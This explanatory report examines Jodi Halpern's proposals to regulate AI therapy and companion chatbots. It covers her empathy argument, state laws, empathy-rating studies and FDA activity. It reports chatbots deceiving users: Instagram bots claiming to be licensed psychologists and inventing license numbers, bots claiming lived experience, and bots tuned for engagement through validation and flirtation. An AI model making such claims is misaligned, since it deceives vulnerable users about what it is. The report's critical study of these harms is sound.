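# Jodi Halpern's calls to regulate AI therapy and companion chatbots

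## What Halpern asks for and why

Jodi Halpern is a psychiatrist and professor of bioethics at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied empathy, often between doctors and patients, for about thirty years. She co-founded Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which trains scientists to consider early in their careers how their work will affect society. Since 2023 she has argued, first in interviews and then in support of legislation, that governments should limit how companies design and sell chatbots that act as therapists or companions.

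A therapy chatbot is a chatbot that a company offers to treat or ease a mental-health problem, whether or not a regulator has reviewed it. One well-known example, Wysa, leads users through cognitive behavioral therapy exercises. A companion chatbot converses like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. Drexel University (2026) gives Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid as examples and cites an estimate that more than half of American teenagers regularly use such programs. California legislators defined companion chatbots by what they can do, so some general-purpose chatbots also count.

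Users do not keep to these categories. Kristen Johansson told NPR, in Michigan Public's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* (2025), that she lost her therapist of five years when the therapist stopped taking insurance and the price of a session rose from $30 to $275. Six months later she was turning every day to ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, for comfort after bad dreams. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist", whose profile advertises expertise in empathy. It reassures a user who writes about sadness, and stage directions in italics describe its expression softening with compassion. A disclaimer in smaller type warns that all of it is fiction.

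Halpern objects to that softening expression. It is simulated empathy, meaning words of care or understanding from a system that, in her view, has no feelings of its own.

### Why she thinks a machine cannot empathize

Halpern made the fullest version of her argument before ChatGPT was released, in a paper with two philosophers at San Francisco State University. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) contends that empathic AI in medical care is "impossible, immoral, or both". It first distinguishes three kinds of empathy. Emotional empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling, cognitive empathy is recognizing what the other person feels, and motivational empathy is the concern that moves someone to help. Halpern and her co-authors grant that AI may become good at cognitive empathy. They worry about a system that has only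 this kind, and they compare it to psychopathic patients, who read other people's emotions very well and feel no remorse.

They define clinical empathy as imagining, guided by emotion, what a particular moment feels like to the patient. A doctor giving a cancer diagnosis resonates with this patient's shifts of feeling rather than working out how people in general take such news, and that resonance guides what she imagines and where she directs her attention. The paper draws on studies of how this helps patients. Patients tend to hint anxiously at a symptom and hold back the rest until they sense that the doctor has noticed their worry. They follow treatment more faithfully when they trust their doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems worried when there is reason to worry. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor was emotionally with them at the diagnosis later sought treatment and support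 more actively.

The three authors say software can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply the result to data about the real one. It has no emotion to steer its attention and no intention to help, so when its output suits the patient, that is partly luck. Their moral objection is that caring words trigger brain responses that belong to dealings between living creatures, and the software is not a living creature. Montemayor and colleagues therefore call simulated empathy the opposite of empathy, because it misleads the person who receives it. Halpern has held this view since. Minh Phuong (2025), in *Controversy grows over AI use in psychological counseling and therapy*, relays her remark to the Spanish newspaper El País that using machines to simulate compassion in order to build intimacy could count as manipulation. She told NPR that the bots are "products, not professionals." A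 user who hears "I care about you" from a bot gives it a kind of trust that it cannot return.

How much of this depends on consciousness is less clear than her interviews suggest. On the mental-health podcast Depresh Mode in August 2024, she said that real empathy would take sentience or consciousness and the ability to feel emotions oneself. Yet according to a footnote in the 2021 paper, the argument does not rest on phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Even a conscious machine, the footnote says, would lack the social and emotional motivation that turns one person's attention toward another. Both versions require the empathizer to be an emotional being. A machine with a good claim to sentience would undermine the interview version but not the paper's, though it is hard to say what evidence could ever count against the paper's version.

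A more practical difficulty is that the clinical studies largely track whether patients *perceive* empathy. If perceiving empathy is what helps patients, a convincing machine might bring the same benefits. *In praise of empathic AI* takes roughly this approach, leaving aside whether language models can be empathic and considering when their expressions of empathy help people. It notes that by some accounts readers find these expressions more empathic than what humans write. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the protocol for a review of research, objects that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so insisting that AI must also feel holds it to a stricter standard than the profession's own.

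Montemayor and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered it with a dilemma. If the patient believes that the machine feels for her, someone has deceived her, and the comfort does not excuse it. If she knows that it does not, she may still find it useful for reflection, but she probably loses the benefits found in the studies, which came from sensing that another person was worried about her. The first half of the argument seems strong, but the second is a prediction that they say needs empirical research. High ratings for written replies do not refute it, because a patient can find a message warm without trusting its writer enough to stay on a medication. The "Psychologist" character does not fit neatly into either half, because the small print discloses what it is but everything in larger print undermines the disclosure.

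### Two kinds of therapy

Halpern does not rule out chatbots in mental health. She divides psychotherapy into two main types, a division she admits is very reductive.

In cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), patients examine their own thoughts and gradually expose themselves to what makes them anxious until the anxiety fades. They do much of this in writing. Halpern told Depresh Mode that when she was training as a psychiatrist thirty years ago, her patients did not have to come every week because they did a lot of the work at home in a journal. Dynamic therapy works through the relationship between patient and therapist. The patient becomes attached to the therapist and brings to the sessions feelings that began with other people, which therapists call transference. Together they work with the feelings that arise. This makes the patient vulnerable, and the therapist needs training to handle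 the attachment.

Halpern accepts chatbots for cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) if they stick to evidence-based methods, work within strict ethical guardrails and operate in coordination with a human therapist. A chatbot can take over the homework in CBT without pretending to be a person. Her example for NPR was someone with social anxiety who practices small steps with a bot, such as talking to a barista, before trying harder conversations. She rejects bots that act as confidants or imitate a deep therapeutic bond because, on her account, the user is the only party to the relationship.

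Halpern calls the acceptable use a "smart journal", a tool for writing down and examining one's own thoughts. The 2021 paper already uses the phrase, and suggests that such a tool could give people feedback on their emotions, much as biofeedback does for the body, and could even strengthen their autonomy. It says "AI feedback on emotions" describes this better than "empathy" does. In 2024 the podcast's host, John Moe, asked whether companies have an ethical duty to present their bots as a form of journaling instead of as a robot therapist. Halpern said she would love to see that standard met.

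Rosebud, a product already on the market, is close to a smart journal. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, described it as a digital journal that uses AI to analyze entries and offer prompts. Its co-founder calls it a companion to therapy. When a user writes about wanting to hurt herself, Rosebud first validates the experience and then suggests professional help. Most people would want it to do so, but validation is one of the things that make a bot seem to care. Halpern's distinction is clear between two schools of therapy but much less clear inside a single program, where a CBT exercise and a tender remark can appear in the same reply.

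### What cheap bots might displace

Halpern agrees that bots make some people feel better. She points out that ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly typed people's words back to them, also helped some of its users. She is concerned about the harms that may come with this comfort.

Halpern thinks chatbots will also harm human care. Because a bot is much cheaper than a clinician, she expects health systems under financial pressure to be tempted to replace clinicians with bots and provide even less human help than they do now. The 2021 paper adds that once hospitals call software empathic, patients may stop expecting empathy from people. On the podcast, Halpern acknowledged that predicting the future is not research, and she gave no figures for how often bots replace people. At least one organization has made such a replacement. In May 2023, according to KQED, the National Eating Disorders Association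 replaced its human-staffed helpline with a chatbot, Tessa, which gave users weight-loss tips until the association took it offline.

But mental-health care is scarce, which is why Johansson turned to ChatGPT. KQED reports that only 43% of American adults with a mental-health condition receive treatment, and that about 55% of US counties have no practicing psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker. For many users, a bot doesn't replace a human provider. Halpern's worry applies best where an institution such as a hospital or a school could spend its budget for human care on software instead, and much less to people who would otherwise go without care.

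Halpern also worries that chatbots will harm people's ability to relate to each other. Her model of empathy, which she calls empathic curiosity, is an interest in another person's experience. In a relationship that interest is mutual, but nobody needs to be curious about a bot. She fears that young people who talk about their emotions mostly with software will never learn the skill, and may not notice that they lack it. She cites a Harvard finding that 61% of young Americans suffer extreme loneliness, which she says correlates closely with hours online. Minh Phuong describes a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less socially active. Both findings are consistent with Halpern's fear but don't establish it, since lonely people may simply spend more time online.

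Halpern favors uses of AI that leave the human relationship alone or make room for it. She supports AI for diagnosis and for research into new treatments, and she is most enthusiastic about medical record-keeping. She says that about 70% of primary care visits involve some mental-health need, which usually goes unmet. She also says that doctors look at the record instead of the patient during the visit, then spend another two and a half hours on paperwork at home in the evening. Software that took over the records would let doctors give patients more of their attention.

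### The rules she proposes

On Depresh Mode, Moe asked Halpern what was at the top of her agenda for regulation. She named three things.

1. Regulators should control how companies advertise bots and what they tell users a bot is. Companies should not claim that a product has empathy or that it loves the user. (She had already objected in the Washington Post to one company's phrase "powered by empathy", which the company then dropped.)
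2. Companies that make mental-health or relationship bots should not be able to use irregular rewards, which arrive at unpredictable times, as from a slot machine, and keep people coming back. She called this the most important of the three.
3. Companies should not supply schoolchildren with bots for empathy-based therapy in place of human therapists. Schools should pay for people, though a child might use a bot between sessions as a smart journal.

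The advertising rule follows from her argument about empathy. If the software has none, it is false to sell it as empathic. The rule for schools combines that argument with her fear of displacement. She said that some companies give bots to schools for free, in the hope that socially anxious children will get used to them and become "customers for life". The rule she ranks highest comes instead from her view of social media, so someone who thinks simulated empathy is harmless could still support it.

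Halpern made these proposals in an interview, and they lack the detail of a bill. She did not say which agency would enforce the rules, or how it would tell an empathy-based bot from a friendly CBT bot. She did not include safety testing, although she called for research on users whom companies had cut off after they mentioned suicide. She added that demand in January 2025, when California's first companion-chatbot bill, SB 243, came before the state Senate. In a statement that California Globe printed, she said that society would never expose minors to other potentially harmful products "without safety testing and guardrails".

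### Her public statements, 2023 to 2026

Halpern says she raised the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos around 2017. Her public interviews began on August 16, 2023, when she appeared on KQED's *How AI Could Transform Mental Health Care* (2023) with the dean of Stanford's medical school and the head of an AI health company. In January 2024 the Berkeley magazine Greater Good interviewed her for *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Human Mental Health?* (2024). On February 8, in *Mental Health's AI Revolution* (2024), an episode of the radio program Conversations on Health Care, she discussed ethical problems in the marketing of these services. The Depresh Mode interview followed in August 2024.

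In 2025 Halpern focused more on children and on legislation. After the January statement, she gave another for a press release from Senator Padilla's office, which was steering SB 243 through the California legislature. By September 30, when the NPR story appeared, she had also advised the California Senate on regulating chatbots. She told NPR that boundaries were especially urgent for children and teenagers, people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and older adults with cognitive difficulties. On October 26 she was a guest on Viewpoints Radio's *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Your Therapist?* (2025).

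In November 2025 Character.AI was about to bar users under 18 from its chatbots. Halpern welcomed the ban, but in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban* she cautioned that children who lost their bots too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. She said some might feel as if a best friend or a boyfriend had just died. The warning is consistent with her theory that children form real attachments to bots whose empathy is fake. Searches turned up no later statement from her on the subject, including in 2026, though she may well have made some that they missed.

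## Marketing chatbots as therapists or as empathic

Halpern's example for the advertising rule is the slogan "powered by empathy". She said on Depresh Mode that a mental-health company removed it from its main website after she objected in the Washington Post. She did not name the company or give a date, and said she did not know what it was saying now. Searches turned up neither the Post article nor the old web page, so her account is the only source found for the removal and for the suggestion that her objection caused it.

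She was harsher about companion apps. She said their makers claim that the bot cares about you or loves you, and she called this false advertising. She also complained that these companies aim ads at Facebook groups for people with serious depression or anxiety. Because they never call themselves mental-health companies, they escape the rules that protect patients.

The charge of false advertising could apply to at least three claims: that a bot is a licensed therapist, that it provides therapy, and that it cares about the user. A regulator would need different evidence to show that each claim is false, and only the claim about caring depends on Halpern's theory of empathy.

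### Licenses, therapy and love

404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes an April 2025 test in which a reporter told a therapist chatbot on Instagram, "I'm severely depressed," and asked about its credentials. The bot falsely claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate, board certification and more than ten years of experience. It also made up a license number, LP94372, and offered to guide the reporter through verifying it. Over several weeks, most of the therapy bots that the reporter pressed for credentials made up similar ones.

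It is harder to say who made the false claim. Other users had built some of the bots with Meta's AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbot characters, and the reporter had built others. The license number appeared during a conversation, so a rule covering only advertisements would miss it. Halpern's proposal also covers how companies describe a bot to users. That arguably includes the bot's own replies, though she did not discuss credentials that the software makes up.

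The law often gives the word "therapy" no particular meaning. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association says in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* that it "is not a legally protected term," so anybody can claim to give it. The outlet found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026, one of which cost $690 a year. Apps were often marketed as "therapy," with small print stating that they could not diagnose or treat disease. OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, which its founder says has had downloads in the six figures, states in its privacy policy that it does not provide treatment or crisis intervention. Executives did not consider this marketing confusing, since the apps carry disclaimers.

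The psychiatrist John Torous told KFF Health News that people who wrongly believe they have received treatment may put off getting it. This harm doesn't depend on whether the bot sounds warm. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, said companies worried about people using their bots for therapy should write a more direct disclaimer: "This is just for fun." That seems about right for a companion app, but it would undersell a decent program of CBT exercises. Halpern's "smart journal" label has the advantage of telling people what the program is good for.

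Halpern objects most to claims that a bot cares, some of which are false on any theory of empathy. In *No license required*, a report from two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) quote lines from a chatbot therapist, including "You can trust me" and "I've lived pieces of this too". The second line is false whatever empathy is, because a program has not lived through anything.

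Halpern's charge of false advertising is stronger against the companion apps than against the company whose slogan, "Powered by empathy," she objected to. The company could reply that it means only cognitive empathy, the recognition of feelings, which Halpern and her co-authors grant that AI may become good at. The slogan is plainly false only if empathy requires feeling something, as it does under Halpern's own definition of clinical empathy. The companion-app claim "It loves you" leaves much less room for such a defense, because recognizing someone's feelings is not love.

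The empathy researcher Anat Perry shares Halpern's view of the emotional part of empathy. According to Nautilus, she told an audience in India that a chatbot that says it feels your pain is "just faking it". But she thinks chatbots can *express* a wish to relieve someone's pain. An advertising rule based on this view would have to distinguish "our bot responds supportively", which may be true, from "our bot cares".

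### What three states forbid

Illinois, Nevada and California have passed laws on AI and mental-health care. KFF Health News describes them as laws against calling chatbots AI therapists, but they differ a good deal in what they forbid.

| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Penalty | In effect since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Offering or advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts; letting AI communicate with clients as a therapist would | Any person or company; licensed professionals | Up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
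| Nevada, AB 406 | Stating or implying that an AI system is a therapist or can provide professional mental-health care; supplying a system programmed to provide it | AI providers, with separate limits for licensed professionals and public schools | Up to $15,000 per violation | July 2025 |
| California, AB 489 | Wording, in advertising or in the program itself, that implies a licensed human is providing the care | Companies that develop or deploy the AI | No fine of its own; licensing boards enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts separately | January 2026 |

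California's law is the narrowest, and it fits the Instagram bots best. It protects licensed titles in both a program's output to users and its maker's advertisements. A bot that gives users an invented license number is a very clear violation. An app that offers "AI therapy" and makes clear that no human is involved might well comply.

Illinois is stricter than Halpern, who told NPR that chatbots can help with CBT in coordination with a real therapist. Illinois lets therapists use AI for paperwork and other support but bars it from holding the therapeutic conversation, even under a therapist's supervision. Her smart journal would probably be allowed there as self-help material, which the law exempts as long as it is not presented as therapy. Nevada's law bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers, which comes closest to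 her demand that schools pay for people to do that work.

None of the three state laws seems to cover a companion app that tells a user it loves her but never claims to treat anyone. To break California's law, the company would have to imply that a licensed human was involved. Nevada's law covers only claims to provide professional care and systems programmed to deliver it, and a declaration of love is neither. Illinois is the least certain, because its definition of therapy includes services meant to "improve" a person's mental health. A companion company that advertised to depression groups, as Halpern says some do, might fall under that definition, but the app's declarations of love would still not be what broke the law. Fortune (2025) reports that some other states regulate apps designed for friendship, but those laws do not cover mental-health care. California's separate companion-chatbot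 laws require some disclosure that a bot is AI, which is different from forbidding it to profess love.

So the three laws deal with licenses and therapy, where the falsehood is easier to prove, and leave out the claim that Halpern most wants regulators to stop. They may even make that gap matter more. Earkick, an app whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, at first avoided calling it a therapist. When users began using the word in their reviews, the company adopted it so that the app would show up in searches. In the autumn of 2025, Fortune reports, Earkick dropped "therapy" and other medical terms again. It had not restricted access in Illinois, where it found the law "very muddy". A company can change its label in an afternoon and leave the program as it was. If the laws lead more companies to sell their bots as friends, users will move toward the products that worry Halpern most. (The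 purpose a maker claims matters in federal law too, where it largely decides whether a product counts as a medical device.)

### What the empathy ratings measured

If people find chatbots more empathic than clinicians, a company might fairly ask why it cannot advertise its chatbot as empathic. The best evidence that people do comes from *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025). They found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots' and professionals' replies to real patients' questions or messages. In 13 of them, raters scored at least one chatbot's replies as significantly more empathic than the professionals'. The other two were in dermatology.

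The team could pool 13 of the studies, all of which used ChatGPT. The average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The team estimated that this equals about two points on a ten-point scale. A randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would score higher than a randomly chosen doctor's reply about 73% of the time. However, results varied widely between studies, from about one standard deviation in the doctors' favor to about two in ChatGPT's.

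The raters in every study were doctors, students, laypeople or patients standing in for the person who had asked. They judged written text rather than care they were receiving. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question about how empathic a reply was. The one study with a validated scale compared ChatGPT with neurologists and found an advantage of only 0.15 for ChatGPT, the smallest in its favor among the pooled results. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers were rated more empathic than the clinicians', but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. Only one of the 15 studies compared ChatGPT with licensed mental-health professionals. ChatGPT scored 0.97 higher, as rated by a psychology undergraduate and an intern who read answers to questions from social media.

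Quartz (2026) objects that such studies scored how the writing looked to observers and did not show whether it helped anyone. It contrasts them with work by the psychologist Christoph Flückiger, whose team pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found that the bond between therapist and patient is one of the most consistent predictors of treatment outcomes. This bond develops over many sessions, while the rating studies mostly looked at single exchanges.

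Halpern can accept all of these ratings, which show that people find a model's messages caring. She objects when a company turns this into a claim that the product cares. Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. Halpern fears instead that the chatbots' warmth will persuade people to trust a product too much. If she is right, higher ratings make honest labeling more urgent. The ratings do count against any suggestion that people can sense the missing feeling from the words alone, since in most of these studies they evidently could not.

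Almost none of the raters knew which replies came from AI. Howcroft and colleagues cite a finding that AI-assisted replies in online emotional-support chats lost their advantage once users learned that AI had helped write them. The 2021 paper predicted roughly the same for patients who know they are talking to a machine.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe studies in which people chose between a human and an AI for empathy. Participants rated the AI's responses as more empathic and said they felt more heard and cared for when they received them. Even trained crisis responders usually scored lower than the AI. Yet people still preferred to receive empathy from a human. Some of the comfort seems to remain when people know it comes from an AI, which weakens the prediction that it would mostly disappear. Halpern could use the preference for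 humans to make a different argument. If people care whether a human or an AI is responding, a company that obscures this is misleading them about something they value.

### People who cannot get a therapist

Strict rules could also leave some people without help. Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that most people who need mental-health care don't get it, and that of those who do, only 40% receive even "minimally acceptable care". In a KFF poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to report using AI tools. Angela Skrzynski, a family physician in New Jersey, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that her patients are usually very open to trying a chatbot once she describes the monthslong wait for a therapist. Wenger similarly says in the Penn State interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available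 to give any.

Halpern's answer on marketing is fairly strong, because a rule about slogans takes no program away from anyone. Skrzynski could offer the same chatbot as a smart journal. Vince Lahey, an Arizona man, told KFF Health News that he shares more secrets with chatbots than with his therapist because "I don't care about their perception of me". He gets that benefit because the bot is not a person, so he doesn't need a company to assure him that it cares. Restricting labels does have a drawback, as Earkick's experience with search suggests, because someone who types "therapy" into an app store may never find a smart journal. But Halpern's own demand concerns claims of empathy and love, and few people need those claims to find help with anxiety.

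Her answer is weaker on two points. First, people without access to care cannot meet her condition that a human therapist be involved. Second, she did not say whether her rule covers only what companies say about their bots or also what the bots say to users. If it covers only the companies' claims, a bot could still tell a lonely user "I care about you," the message Halpern considers most misleading. If it also covers the bots' replies, some people will lose words that comfort them, and Cameron argues that researchers should take people seriously when they say they value such words. The broader version fits her argument better, but the loss would fall on the users with the fewest alternatives, and she has not offered evidence that they would be better off.

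## Testing and accountability on the model of medical products

On Depresh Mode, Halpern said that companion companies don't go through any channels at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that reviews drugs and medical devices. She said companies that call themselves mental-health or behavioral-health companies at least go through some.

She was probably too generous to the first group. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes most mental-health apps on the market as consumer wellness products, which the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorized. A company can call itself a mental-health company and still avoid review if it is careful in its claims about what its product does.

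### One chatbot, two descriptions

Under the intended-use rule in federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A chatbot might lead users through breathing exercises and ask them to write down their anxious thoughts. If the maker sells it as a way to manage stress, it can count as a general wellness product, which the FDA does not review. If the maker says the same program helps treat an anxiety disorder, the FDA can regulate it as a medical device. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists both claims among the examples in guidance that the agency revised in January 2026.

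The FDA can infer a maker's intent from a product's design and distribution as well as from the maker's words. An advertisement aimed at a Facebook group for people with major depression might therefore count as evidence of a medical purpose, even if the maker doesn't describe the app as medical. If so, the agency could already regulate some of the companies Halpern complained about. But it chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk devices, such as a program that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when they feel anxious. It might treat a simple version of Halpern's smart journal the same way.

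Many makers of AI health software try to keep their products in the wellness category, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended this approach at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025. His company's app, Ash, supports users with stress and relationship problems and tells them repeatedly that it cannot diagnose anyone. He asked the advisers to affirm that such products can remain low-risk. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research center, argued at the same meeting that wellness and treatment overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

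Her objection applies even more strongly to general-purpose chatbots. Large language models regularly function as mental-health tools, according to Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*. A rule based on the maker's intended purpose is hard to apply when users choose the purpose themselves.

### How far Halpern takes the comparison

In the September 2025 NPR interview, published by Michigan Public, Halpern called bots "products, not professionals", comparing them with clinicians rather than with drugs. She said the bots create powerful attachments without the ethical training or oversight to handle them. She added that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, does not bind the companies and that users are not talking to a therapist.

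The reporter, Windsor Johnston, paraphrased two further points. The first is that companies often design bots to maximize engagement instead of mental health, so the bots offer more reassurance, validation and even flirtation to keep users coming back. The second is that without regulation there are no consequences when things go wrong. That is overstated if consequences include lawsuits. Gaia Bernstein notes in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, that a teenager's parents sued Character.AI in late 2024 over his suicide. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor to social media. But Halpern wanted limits in place before anyone was injured, and these lawsuits came afterward.

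She also told NPR that many people hide their chatbot use from their therapist for fear of judgment. The therapist then cannot help them understand their relationship with the chatbot, and conflicting advice can undermine the treatment. A prescription would at least let the prescriber know about the chatbot, and most FDA-authorized digital mental-health devices require one.

Halpern does not demand FDA approval in these statements, and it was not among her three requests on Depresh Mode. Her call for safety testing of products for minors comes closest. At the November 2025 meeting, Sneha Dave, who leads the patient group Generation Patient, went further and urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices.

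### Users cut off after mentioning suicide

Halpern most wanted researchers to study the harm of abandonment. A bot would ask intimate questions, say that it cared, and draw a depressed user into talking about the illness. If the user then mentioned suicidal thoughts, which are common in depression, the bot and the company would end the relationship. The user would get a hotline number of the kind "we can all get from Googling for one second", but no "warm handoff" to a person who could take over.

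Halpern compared this to a psychiatrist who builds a trusting relationship with a patient and then, at the first mention of suicide, orders her out of the office for good. She wanted to know whether it leads to more suicide attempts and deaths, and called the need for that research a public health emergency. She also said she had not checked the companies' practices for three or four months and that they might be improving.

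A year later she told NPR about the opposite failure, in which users expressed suicidal intent and the bots did not flag it. Fixing that failure could make the first one worse. Bernstein lists state laws and bills that would require companies to flag conversations about self-harm, provide help resources, notify a parent or the authorities, or freeze the interaction. If a company freezes the interaction and nobody is ready to take over, the result is close to the first failure Halpern described.

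Two studies from 2025 tested how chatbots reply to messages about suicide. Pichowicz and colleagues, in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, sent 29 chatbots scripted messages describing increasing danger. None met the researchers' standard for an adequate response, though about half met a looser one. McBain and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. None of the three chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, but they did not reliably distinguish the intermediate levels of risk.

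Companies have since released newer models, so the failure rates may have changed. The larger limitation for Halpern's purposes is that both studies graded replies to scripted messages, so neither could show what a real user, attached to a bot after months of confiding in it, would do if it suddenly stopped answering. Some indirect evidence suggests that the loss would matter. Bernstein reports that adults in intimate relationships with companion bots became very distressed when an update changed a bot's personality. She also cites a 2024 study of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. This finding is self-reported and lacks a comparison group, but it suggests that ending the conversation could take away something protective.

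A proper test would randomly assign users either to a company's existing practice or to something better, and then follow them over time. It would be unethical to cut users off just to see what happens. One group might get a hotline number and a closed chat, if that is what the company already does. Another might get the number while the bot stays in the conversation, and a third might be transferred live to a crisis counselor. The researchers would record how many people in each group spoke to a human, how their suicidal thoughts changed over the next days and weeks, and how many attempted suicide. They would also need to measure each user's attachment to the bot beforehand, because Halpern claims that the bond makes the cutoff more dangerous.

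Such a trial would have to be very large. If, for illustration, 1% of these users attempted suicide within a month and a cutoff raised the figure to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few university laboratories could recruit that many, but a large company could. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The companies hold the data that would answer Halpern's question, but a voluntary system gives them little reason to publish unfavorable results.

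### What the Therabot trial tested

Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, shows what clinical evidence for a therapy bot can look like. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, described its development at the FDA's advisory meeting. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), his team first trained models on peer-support forums and then on psychotherapy transcripts, but both approaches produced unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write and select training conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy.

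*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot in 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, put the other 104 on a waiting list, and followed both groups to the eighth week. At four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

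These are good results, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting nothing, while people given a new app receive attention and expect to improve. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the therapy in Therabot's replies, or whether a workbook or a human therapist would have done better. The FDA's advisers later asked for stronger comparisons for this kind of product. The trial's eight weeks were also short for a condition that often returns.

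Jacobson told the advisers that his team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians, which is roughly the arrangement Halpern accepts. It does not show that the same software would be safe for someone using it without that supervision.

Therabot's users formed a strong bond with it even though it is a CBT bot, which is harder to fit into Halpern's division between two kinds of therapy. Jacobson said that its design continually signals that it is a tool, and that developers should direct the bond toward treatment instead of companionship. If developers can do that reliably, Halpern should probably distinguish between bonds used for treatment and bonds used for companionship, rather than between schools of therapy.

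As of September 2025, this was the only randomized trial of a generative AI therapy bot. NPR reported that month that it was the only one of an AI therapy bot of any kind, but researchers had run trials of scripted bots such as Woebot years earlier.

### What Washington has done

The FDA convened its advisers on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Staff first asked them about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The advisers saw benefits, including shorter waits, and wanted trials to measure how people function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. They considered nonprescription versions much riskier, especially one that would diagnose and treat several conditions without a clinician.

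Then staff asked about prescribing the chatbot to children. According to Law360, the group sat in silence until its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." The minutes record a demand for large pediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians.

The meeting produced advice but no rules. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. It suggests a possible framework that would base requirements on how independently a device acts and how much harm an error could do, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. It also suggests assessing a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess trainees, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The agency stated in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical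 Devices* that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. On November 3, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy.

As of late September, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI product for a mental-health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on an app maker's website, found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list. The FDA is running a pilot program, TEMPO, for digital devices that patients use alongside clinician-supervised treatment for conditions including depression and anxiety.

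The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against companion apps without classifying them as medical products. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Halpern has raised similar concerns. The commission issued the orders only to gather information and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

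The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using bots that simulate human relationships. A second Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would let children use companion bots with a parent's consent. Neither bill, as introduced, would require companies to prove that their bots are safe for adults.

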